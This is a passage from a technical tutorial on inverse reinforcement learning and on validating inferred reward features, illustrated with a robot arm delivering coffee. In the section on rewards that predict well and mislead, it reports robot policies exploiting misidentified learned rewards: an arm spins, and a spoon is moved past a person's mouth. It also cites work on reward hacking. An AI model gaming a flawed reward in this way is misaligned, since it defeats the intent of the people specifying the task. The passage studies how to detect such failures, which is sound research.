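Layout matters as much as sample size. In the nearly redundant version of the second room, where the routes differ by 2 in distance to the person and 1.8 in distance to the laptop, w_L = 5(L₁ − L₂). Ten choices per room give a laptop weight of 0 ± 13.5. Matching the ±0.7 from the original rooms would take 4,000 choices in each room, so moving the laptop is a much better use of the demonstrator's time than collecting more choices.

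### What a prior contributes

Bayesian IRL represents this uncertainty as a posterior over the weights, like the one used to estimate situational confidence. A wide posterior means a weight is still uncertain. With few demonstrations, the posterior also depends heavily on the prior, which is what the engineer believed before seeing them.

If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero and the data give a roughly normal estimate, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by their precisions. With ten choices per room, the estimate has a variance of about 0.12, or a precision of about 8.4. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 has a precision of 1, and one with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a precision of about 11.

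| Prior standard deviation | Person weight, 10 choices per room | Person weight, 100 choices per room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 ± 0.64 | 0.99 ± 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 ± 0.44 | 0.88 ± 0.20 |

With ten choices, the narrow prior cuts the estimate by more than half, and the interval now just includes zero. An engineer who chose that prior to keep the reward simple could conclude that the person may not matter. With a hundred choices, the prior makes little difference.

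A prior also gives a finite answer when the demonstrator never takes the less favoured route, but most of that answer comes from the prior. If the demonstrator takes the favoured route on all ten trips in both rooms, the most probable person weight is 1.6 with a prior standard deviation of 1, and 2.1 with a standard deviation of 2. If the bystander never moved, the posterior for the person weight is the same as the prior. Fitting the reward under two different priors and comparing each posterior with its prior reveals both problems.

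### Precise and wrong

Both kinds of error bars are reliable only if the model of the demonstrator is right. Suppose a demonstrator has weights of 2 for the person and 1 for the laptop, with β = 1, but gets distracted on one trip in five and picks a route at random. They take the route farther from the person on 90% of trips in the first room and 80% in the second. A learner that assumes noisy rationality converts these to log odds of 2.18 and 1.42, and infers weights of 0.90 and 0.19.

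The smaller overall size of the weights would be harmless, because β can absorb it, but their ratio has also changed. The laptop matters half as much as the person, but the learner infers that it matters about a fifth as much. With 100 choices per room, the estimated laptop weight is 0.19 ± 0.20, which is consistent with zero. With 10,000, the uncertainty shrinks to ± 0.02, but the estimate is still 0.19.

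The inferred weights still rank the correct route higher in both rooms. They fail in a third room, where one route passes 1 unit farther from the person and 3 units closer to the laptop than the other. That route is worse by 1 under the demonstrator's own weights but better by 0.33 under the inferred weights.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions for this kind of partial success. Suppose a demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, as the distracted one does. With unlimited data, a learner using the Boltzmann model will find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, in the same environment. If the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, its model of the demonstrator can be wrong only in the value of β. If the learner instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, that assumption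 must be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the results for the Boltzmann model.

#### Can a tiny modelling error ruin the reward?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model stay small in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and then a more hopeful one. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly. (For scale, it is about 1.5 if the person takes a route 88% of the time and the model predicts 12%.)

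A pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of human behaviour, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are those in the dataset, but whose reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the maximum possible.

In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with a higher θ prefer larger numbers. The learner sees a single choice, very close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1. The person's θ is actually near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny window around that one. If the window is a trillionth wide, they choose from it less than once in a thousand times. The model of the person is therefore almost perfectly accurate, but the learner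 still infers nearly the opposite of the person's real preference.

One such choice favours the wrong answer by only about 2.7 to 1, so a Bayesian learner would still be unsure. But the theorem holds for datasets of any size, given a person with a quirk at every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right.

The theorem that bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of every action, as a function of those parameters, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount c and so has a single peak. On average over datasets, the squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence, so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The assumption can fail in simple tasks. For example, in the paper's three-by-three grid, moving up is best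 when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

It also fails with either room alone, because one room isn't enough to determine both weights. Hong and colleagues rule out such ambiguity by assuming that the data determine the reward uniquely, so their reassuring result applies only after an engineer has dealt with correlated features.

They also bound the effect of two common human errors, misjudging what actions will do and undervaluing the future. For the second, the KL divergence is at most

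2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the learner's. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 167. The bound is correct but far too loose to be useful.

The experiments are more informative. In three grid worlds where moves went astray 30% of the time, simulated people underestimated that risk or were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated players who misjudged the engine or hadn't finished learning. The researchers then trained a policy on the play of ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards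 this policy, the inferred reward improved steadily.

In each of these tests, however, only one number was unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With one unknown, the learner can't attribute one feature's influence to another, which is the main worry when a feature is missing.

#### The harsher result

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise how Hong's team measured error, because two sets of parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated, and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

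They prove that, by this measure, the usual noisy models give no guarantee when the observed policy differs even slightly from the model's prediction. Nearly opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. A person with a weight of 0.01 for distance to the bystander takes the farther route 50.5% of the time in each room, and one with a weight of −0.01 takes it 49.5% of the time. It would take roughly 38,000 choices to tell either from a coin toss. Fixing the size of the reward doesn't help if the reward can otherwise take any form, because shaping that never affects behaviour can make up nearly all of that size.

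They also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. Suppose the person's γ is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. The learner can add 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing its predictions. For a person with γ = 0.91, the harmless addition would be 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the learner's reward has an extra −0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in a state beside the laptop, that is a penalty of 10 for going there. A robot that later planned with the correct discount factor would avoid the laptop for no reason. Slightly wrong dynamics can cause similar errors by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

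The two papers disagree less than their tones suggest. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, including those with enormous shaping terms, and they acknowledge that restricting the rewards might remove some of their counterexamples. A short list of features that vary separately is such a restriction, though it is safe only if the list is complete. An engineer with four well-separated coffee features is closer to the conditions of the optimistic theorem, while the negative results are a much greater concern for one who trains a neural network on the raw state.

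### Being wrong about what the person could have done

To infer preferences from a choice, the learner has to assume which alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

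The same mistake can lead the learner to the opposite conclusion in the coffee task. Suppose the demonstrator cares about the bystander and the wide path would be better by 2 units of reward, but they can't push the heavy arm that far, so they take the direct path in all ten deliveries. If a learner assumes both paths were available and compares the demonstrator's true preference with its exact opposite, each delivery favours the opposite by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. After ten deliveries, the odds are about 485 million to 1 that the demonstrator wants the cup near the bystander. A learner that knew only the direct path was possible would correctly learn nothing from these deliveries.

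In four grid worlds containing lava, Freedman and colleagues drew the person's options and the robot's assumed options at random, then measured the reward lost through the robot's mistake. The median loss was zero in every condition, but the averages differed a great deal:

| Was the best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's options | 0.04 |
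| Yes | All of the person's options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's options, plus others | 2.06 |

The largest loss in the last condition was 24.7. In that condition, the person could choose the best option available to them and it could still be the worst on the robot's list. In one case, the person chose the better of two poor paths, and the robot inferred that they wanted long routes through lava.

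The first two rows are symmetric because, if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the sets turns any harm into an equal benefit. The average over both cases is therefore zero.

A realistic bias in the simulated person also caused the robot to make an error. In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "the end", while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The person therefore never considered a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot wrongly inferred that they had rejected that path, which led to a loss of 0.67.

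Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Their evidence is modest, since the gain of 0.04 in the second row comes from 24 cases with a standard deviation of 0.49. The suggestion would also be bad advice for the demonstrator who can't reach the wide path. Asking them to move the arm along that path once, before recording anything, would show whether to include it among the assumed options.

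### Learning from people of unequal skill

When several people teach the arm, the differences between their demonstrations contain information about who is making mistakes, which ordinary IRL discards. Suppose there are four paths, each either close to or far from the person and either close to or far from the laptop. Staying far from the person is worth 0.6, and staying far from the laptop is worth 0.4. One teacher always stays far from the person but passes close to the laptop, and another does the reverse. In the pooled data, half the deliveries are far from the person and half are far from the laptop. Choosing among the four paths at random would give the same averages, so maximum entropy IRL gives both features a weight of zero.

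Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that when everyone provides the same amount of data, the policy from ordinary IRL performs only as well as the average demonstrator. Their alternative gives demonstrator i a personal bias εᵢ and a personal consistency βᵢ. In a task without randomness,

Pᵢ(τ) ∝ exp(βᵢ(w + εᵢ)·φ(τ)).

The algorithm estimates the shared weights w along with each person's bias and consistency, βᵢ. It updates w using the difference between each person's feature counts and those the model predicts, and gives more influence to people with a higher βᵢ.

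The method was tested on grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, who gave 40 trajectories each, under 121 combinations of bias and consistency. On average, the learned policy performed 30.3% better than the one from maximum entropy IRL. The gain was largest when demonstrators were consistent but biased, so modelling noise alone would have missed much of it. In Lunar Lander, where demonstrators were both biased and inconsistent, the method scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 0.68 times as much. On two Atari games, it beat the standard method by 17% when learning from recordings of human play combined with simulated expert play.

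The division between shared weights and personal bias is partly arbitrary, and Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee of recovering the true reward. The basic model can set the shared weights w to zero and explain everyone through their biases, so for neural networks they add a penalty on squared deviations. This penalty pulls the shared weights towards the average across people. If three equally consistent people give the bystander a weight of 0.6 and two forget the bystander, the shared weight ends up near 0.36. If all five forget, the method treats the omission as their common goal. With a single teacher, it can't separate bias from reward.

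#### Limits instead of averages

The 2026 method of Kim and colleagues can do better with the two complementary teachers. It keeps every reward consistent with a stated limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. The teacher who neglects the laptop loses 0.4, and the one who neglects the person loses 0.6. Suppose an engineer knows these limits and that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The first limit requires a laptop weight of at most 0.4, and the second requires a person weight of at most 0.6. The only weights that satisfy both are 0.6 for the person and 0.4 for the laptop. The best path under those weights is far from both the person and the laptop, and neither teacher demonstrated it.

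Looser limits of 0.5 and 0.7 would leave person weights from 0.5 to 0.7, and the best path would be the same. Limits of 0.3 and 0.5 would leave no weights, which would at least show clearly that something is wrong.

They prove two general versions of this result. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the stated limits are tight, then optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The same can hold without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's behaviour rules it out. Both results assume that the limits never exclude the true reward.

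Their test used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, they trained a small language model on five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred a fully correct answer to a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

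When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The method is still attractive for finding missing features because it keeps a range of answers. If every teacher avoids the laptop and passes close to the bystander, a limit of 0.6 allows any person weight from 0 to 0.6, whereas ordinary IRL would produce a weight implying that the teachers like passing close.

#### Adding recordings of unknown quality

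An engineer may also have recordings from people whose skill nobody has checked. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) adds these to maximum entropy IRL by penalizing reward functions that score similar trajectories very differently. The paper cites nothing later than 2013, so the method is older than the publication date suggests.

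In a simulated highway task, the learner had one expert trajectory and 20 unlabelled ones. The expert kept to the left-hand lanes, although the true reward didn't require it. The unlabelled trajectories reduced collisions and off-road driving when at least 15% of them came from the expert's distribution. When none did, the learner performed worse than it did without them, and adding more lowered its performance further.

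The penalty can also weaken the effect of a feature that matters. The method measures similarity by exp(−‖difference in feature counts‖²/2σ). The wide and direct coffee paths differ by 1.0 in distance to the person and 0.5 in distance to the laptop. With σ = 5, the value used on the highway, their similarity is 0.88 out of 1, so the method discourages any reward that clearly separates them. If distance to the person isn't on the feature list, two paths that differ only in that distance have a similarity of exactly 1. Unlabelled recordings are therefore more useful for filling in the weights of known features than for discovering a new one.

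### Noise that hides a feature and noise that imitates one

Lapses unrelated to the room's layout tend to hide features because they pull every choice probability towards 50%, and weak preferences are the first to become indistinguishable from zero. Pooling demonstrations from people with opposite habits also hides features, as it did with the two complementary teachers. A physical limit that prevents the demonstrator from acting on a preference has the same effect, although a learner that doesn't account for the limit may infer the opposite preference instead.

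Errors that vary with the layout are more likely to look like a missing feature. A right-handed demonstrator may find it easier to swing the arm to the left, and if the bystander usually sits on the right, this looks like consideration for the bystander. A demonstrator who wrongly believes that the arm jerks near the edge of the table will avoid the edge, and a learner will conclude that the demonstrator dislikes the edge itself. Economists who follow the approach that Rawat and Rust describe would attribute the leftover variation in such data to something the analyst can't observe. They would be partly right, but the unobserved factor here is a habit or a belief, not a goal the robot should adopt.

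When the list of candidate features is long, an irrelevant one can match the demonstrations by chance. Suppose ten deliveries each go left or right at random, and an irrelevant candidate also favours left or right at random each time. The chance that it agrees with at least nine of the ten choices, or disagrees with at least nine, is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. The chance that at least one candidate does so is 35% with 20 independent candidates and 89% with 100. A language model can easily suggest 100 features, so the best match among them needs much stronger evidence than a candidate the engineer named beforehand.

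Depending on the order of the deliveries, a demonstrator's tiredness can be mistaken for a response to a feature. Suppose the demonstrator's arms tire and the cup sinks steadily from 30 cm above the table to 20 cm over ten deliveries, and the bystander arrives after the fifth. The cup is then 5.6 cm lower on average when the bystander is present, and every delivery with the bystander is lower than every delivery without. A random ordering would produce that split only once in 252 times, so it looks like convincing evidence that the demonstrator lowers the cup for the bystander. If the bystander is instead present for every second delivery, the difference shrinks to 1.1 cm.

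## Checking an inferred feature before acting on it

Tiredness, habit and coincidence can make an irrelevant feature look important, so an engineer should try to disprove a candidate feature before a robot acts on it. The obvious test is to hold back a few demonstrations and check whether the new reward predicts them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as one way to judge how well a reward generalises. A reward that fails this test is probably wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that the feature matters.

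### Rewards that predict well and mislead

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced between 0% and 100% of the actions of expert policies for simulated robots with random ones. This produced trajectories of varying quality, and they used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. They trained a neural network reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

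| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun because the learned reward kept rising as the arm moved faster. In the training data, high speed had been correlated with slightly higher reward. In the feeding task, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front in most of the training data, and the network had learned to use the signed difference between their positions instead of the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

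The learned reward rated the failing policies above the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task), so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. The new comparisons came from the same source as the training data and shared its accidental correlations. Training a policy then drove the robot into situations that neither set covered. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar failure in a grid world, where a learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment but gave significantly different values in another. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion.

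Information that a policy can do without may still be essential for learning its reward. In another experiment by Tien's team, a feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network received information about what happened to the food, but only 4.0% of the time when that information was hidden. In the hidden case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without the same information.

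### A claim about the bystander

The coffee numbers in this section are invented. The robot's reward uses cup tilt, height and distance to the laptop, and a single-feature test has shown that the policy ignores the bystander. The engineer suspects that the demonstrator relies on distance to the bystander, but still needs to check this.

In ten deliveries, the laptop and the bystander were always on the same side of the table, and the demonstrator passed on the other side nine times. As in the earlier table-edge example, the favoured route has an 88% chance under each candidate feature, so each choice on which two candidates disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The laptop and bystander candidates favoured the same route in all ten deliveries, so the odds between them are still even.

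### Predict choices where the candidates disagree

The engineer moves the laptop to the opposite side from the bystander and writes down what each candidate feature predicts before anyone touches the arm. The demonstrator makes four deliveries and avoids the bystander in three. The bystander feature correctly predicts three deliveries and the laptop feature one, so the odds in favour of the bystander feature are exp(4), or about 55 to 1.

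If the demonstrator had avoided the laptop instead, the bystander would have been a stand-in for the laptop. An even split would be harder to interpret, since it could come from somebody who cares equally about both or about neither. A third layout, with the bystander and the laptop both on one side and nothing on the other, could distinguish these two cases.

The new layout can introduce its own confound. A bystander who changes sides usually brings a chair, so the demonstrator may be steering around the chair rather than the bystander. Placing an empty chair on the laptop's side would show which one the demonstrator is avoiding. It also helps not to tell the demonstrator what the test is about, because someone who knows may take more care than usual around the bystander.

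### Delete a feature known to matter

An engineer can estimate how often a search would find a missing feature by removing a known one and running the search again. Bobu and colleagues did this in their robot experiments, as did Benac and colleagues with medical data. For the comparison method, deep IRL, Bobu's team recorded 20 demonstrations per removed feature. Some focused on that feature, some on the one the robot already had, and some on both. This mix was fair to deep IRL, but it makes the missing feature easier to recover than it would be in a kitchen, where people who don't realise the robot is missing something have no reason to focus their demonstrations on it.

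A language model can also pass the test by guessing the deleted feature from what it learned in training, without using the demonstrations. Suppose the engineer deletes cup tilt, and a language model that sees the recordings proposes it in nine runs out of ten. Without the recordings, it still proposes tilt in eight out of ten, because tilted cups commonly spill coffee. The nine successes are therefore almost no evidence that the search can learn from demonstrations.

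A planted preference is a better test. The engineer asks the demonstrator to make five extra deliveries while keeping the cup away from a fruit bowl, and doesn't mention this rule in the language model's prompt. The model's suggestions include the bowl in seven of ten runs with the recordings and in none without them. The search therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting an unusual preference, at least one that somebody follows strictly. If the bowl had appeared in only one run, the claim about the bystander could still be true, but the engineer couldn't conclude from the lack of other suggestions that the list was complete.

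A deleted feature may also fail to reappear because another feature has the same effect. If the planned path is the same without the deleted feature, leaving it out is harmless in that room but may not be in another.

### Add a feature known not to matter

The opposite danger is that the procedure accepts almost any feature. To test for this, the engineer adds 20 fake features, each of which favours the left or right route at random in every delivery. Distance to the bystander has matched 12 of the 14 choices so far. Each fake feature has a 0.6% chance of matching at least 12, and there is a 12% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The expected result is that none is accepted. If several are, the engineer should tighten the acceptance rule before trusting any feature it has accepted.

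Random features are the easiest to reject, so it's worth adding some real but irrelevant measurements too. Tien and colleagues found that such measurements did serious damage in the reaching task, where the network's inputs included joint angles and speeds that had no effect on the true reward. The policy got worse almost in proportion to how many of them remained. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had used a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in the wrong form. A procedure can pass the addition test and still make that mistake.

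Hwang and colleagues ran a similar test on the networks in their real-robot experiment. Five times, they added random noise to the parts of the state that a preference didn't involve, and they measured how much the reward varied. Masked IRL's reward varied less than the alternatives' rewards. However, low variation is reassuring only when the predictions are also good, because a reward that ignores everything, including the bystander, doesn't vary at all.

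### Refit without each delivery

Before refitting, the engineer decides that the bystander must stay at least 20 times as likely as the laptop whichever delivery is left out. Leaving out any of the original ten doesn't change the odds, because the two candidates agree about all of them. Leaving out one of the three deliveries that favoured the bystander cuts the odds from 55:1 to 7.4:1, so the check fails. Leaving out two makes the odds even.

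This doesn't show that the claim is false, only that it rests on three deliveries. The engineer should watch those recordings for accidents, such as somebody bumping the arm, and then repeat the layout. (Discarding the one delivery that favoured the laptop would raise the odds to 403 to 1, which is a good reason not to discard deliveries for disagreeing.)

The demonstrator makes six more deliveries with the laptop opposite the bystander and an empty chair beside the laptop. The demonstrator avoids the bystander in five of them. The bystander feature now matches 17 of all 20 deliveries and the laptop feature matches 11, which gives odds of about 163,000 to 1 in favor of the bystander feature. The odds stay above 22,000 to 1 if the engineer leaves out any one delivery, and above 2,900 to 1 if the engineer leaves out any two. The empty chair makes it unlikely that the demonstrator was only avoiding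 furniture.

This check is still necessary with a large dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models from people's votes using the same formula as the preference questions above. Removing two of its 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the top two models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

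Trying every pair of votes would have required more than a billion refits. Huang and colleagues instead estimate which votes matter most, remove those, and refit exactly. The exact refit confirms any change they report, but their method can miss others. With 20 deliveries there are only 190 pairs, so the engineer can try them all.

Refitting a neural network even once per demonstration may be too slow. Influence functions give a faster estimate by calculating how a small change in one example's weight would affect the trained network. *CUPID* (2025) uses them to estimate each demonstration's effect on a robot policy's performance, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses them to choose training data for robots.

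None of these methods detects an error that every delivery shares, such as a habit of swinging the arm the easier way.

### Retrain the policy and measure regret

The engineer now includes distance to the bystander in the reward and trains a new policy. Comparing the new reward's weights with the demonstrator's is not a reliable way to judge it, because two rewards with close weights can rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewards can also be far apart and still rank every policy identically.

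The coffee task has milder examples. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for the bystander and 0.4 for the laptop. Weights of 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.72 away from the true weights but always lead to the same path as they do. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are only 0.14 away but can lead to a different path. If one path passes 1.0 farther from the bystander and 1.2 closer to the laptop than another, the equal weights lead to the second path, though the first is better under the true weights, and the regret is 0.12.

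Computing regret requires the true weights, so outside a simulation the engineer has to try a plausible range. Suppose a new layout has three paths. The direct path has a bystander count of 3.0 and a laptop count of 3.5, the wide path has 4.0 and 3.0, and a very wide path has 4.4 and 2.2. The old policy takes the direct path and the retrained one takes the wide path. With a laptop weight of 0.4, their regrets are:

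| True bystander weight | Old policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The retrained policy does well even if the inferred weight is wrong by half, but this calculation assumes that the engineer has measured the right feature. If the demonstrator is worried about the bystander's elbow and the robot measures distance to the middle of the chair, the results in the table will look just as good. The engineer should therefore also show the demonstrator both policies' paths in new layouts and ask which is better. If the demonstrator prefers the retrained policy in 11 of 12 layouts, the remaining one is worth examining because it may involve another feature that isn't on the list.

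If the new policy is no better, the feature may be right but in a form the reward can't use. In Tien's scratching task, the network received all the measurements needed to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it never learned to combine them. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added that information as a direct input.

#### Start the new policy from scratch

Some methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy can behave well even when the reward is poor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing each learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training between rounds of feedback improved its performance but made the new policies worse. They suspect that the feedback came to cover mostly good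 behaviour, so the reward learned little about the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with.

Another test used a two-room grid world where the agent should stay in the inner room. New policies trained on a single reward network were inconsistent, and some earned almost no reward. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, apparently because it reduced the spuriously high values that single networks gave to places the data didn't cover.

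*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for rewards corrected with human feedback. New policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The engineer should therefore retrain several times from different starting points, and for longer than seems necessary.

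### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a policy can be slow, and a bad reward can still produce a good policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the robot learns that C is better than B. The robot behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C, the worst outcome.

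Their alternative is a distance between rewards called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It ignores the harmless effects of potential shaping and rescaling. The first step removes any shaping by standardising each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average E is over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions that the engineer chooses. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward, the term −R(s, A, S′) adds it back, and the other terms cancel the rest. The engineer then draws a sample of transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, and converts it to a distance:

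D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

The coffee reward depends only on the state, so ρ is simply the correlation between two rewards across the sampled next states. If distance to the bystander and distance to the laptop vary independently and by the same amount, the distances from the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are:

| Learned weights (bystander, laptop) | EPIC distance |
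|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0.47 |

The last reward ignores the bystander, and EPIC detects this. But if the bystander sits right behind the laptop in every sampled state, so that the two distances rise and fall together, the correlation is 1 and EPIC gives this reward a distance of 0. EPIC can detect the omission only if the sample includes layouts where the two distances don't rise and fall together.

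Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a reward that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot in a maze, where it was far too high. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random exploration and nearly zero on transitions from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on this reward scored about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues found that the choice of sample could reverse a comparison between two rewards. Measured on the data used for reward learning, a reward trained with noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained with perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was farther away when measured on the situations that policies reached during training (0.164 against 0.130).

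Gleave's team also prove a limit on regret. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the learned one, the loss from using R_B's best policy is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K is large if the sample underrepresents transitions that the best policies make. With K = 10, a reward size of 0.5, γ = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the limit is 80. A policy that earned 0.5 at every step would collect only 5 in total, so the limit says nothing useful here.

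Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC because it sometimes gives a nonzero distance between rewards that rank all policies identically, and because a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee low regret relative to what is at stake. Their STARC distances also remove differences that only affect how a reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and Abate used one of these distances in their work on misspecification, and consider it the right measure because a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But estimates of STARC distances can be poor in continuous tasks. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance was 0.

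Neither distance solves the engineer's main problem, which is that the demonstrator's true reward can't be observed directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger clusters. That is risky when a feature is missing, because every method that lacks the bystander's position will omit it from the reward. It is safer to use the distance to compare the reward before and after adding the feature, across the layouts where the robot will work. If the distance is close to zero, either the feature barely matters in those layouts or the sample doesn't distinguish it from the other features.

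### How often researchers run these tests

McKinney and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier work had mostly evaluated the policy trained alongside the reward, and that papers that trained a new policy on the learned reward usually gave the result only a short section. They were writing mainly about preference learning, and found more retraining and transfer tests in work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

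Several studies now include tests on new preferences and new layouts. Hwang and colleagues tested on preferences and object positions that their network hadn't seen, and on a real arm with 12 layouts, although two experts gave all the real demonstrations. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested their calibrated features on ten new rewards in each of three simulated environments. The test states were also new but came from the same pool of 10,000 as the training states, so the test covers new goals more than new surroundings.

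Tests on new people are harder to find. The 12 participants in Forsey-Smerek's user study each taught their own preferences, so the study shows that different people can use the method, but not that a feature learned from one person predicts another's choices. Dennler's work on the Kuri robot came closer to testing this, because one group of people evaluated features learned from another. If a robot has a single teacher, testing on new layouts matters more than testing on new people, but a robot that will serve a whole household should pass the test with each person who will hand it coffee.
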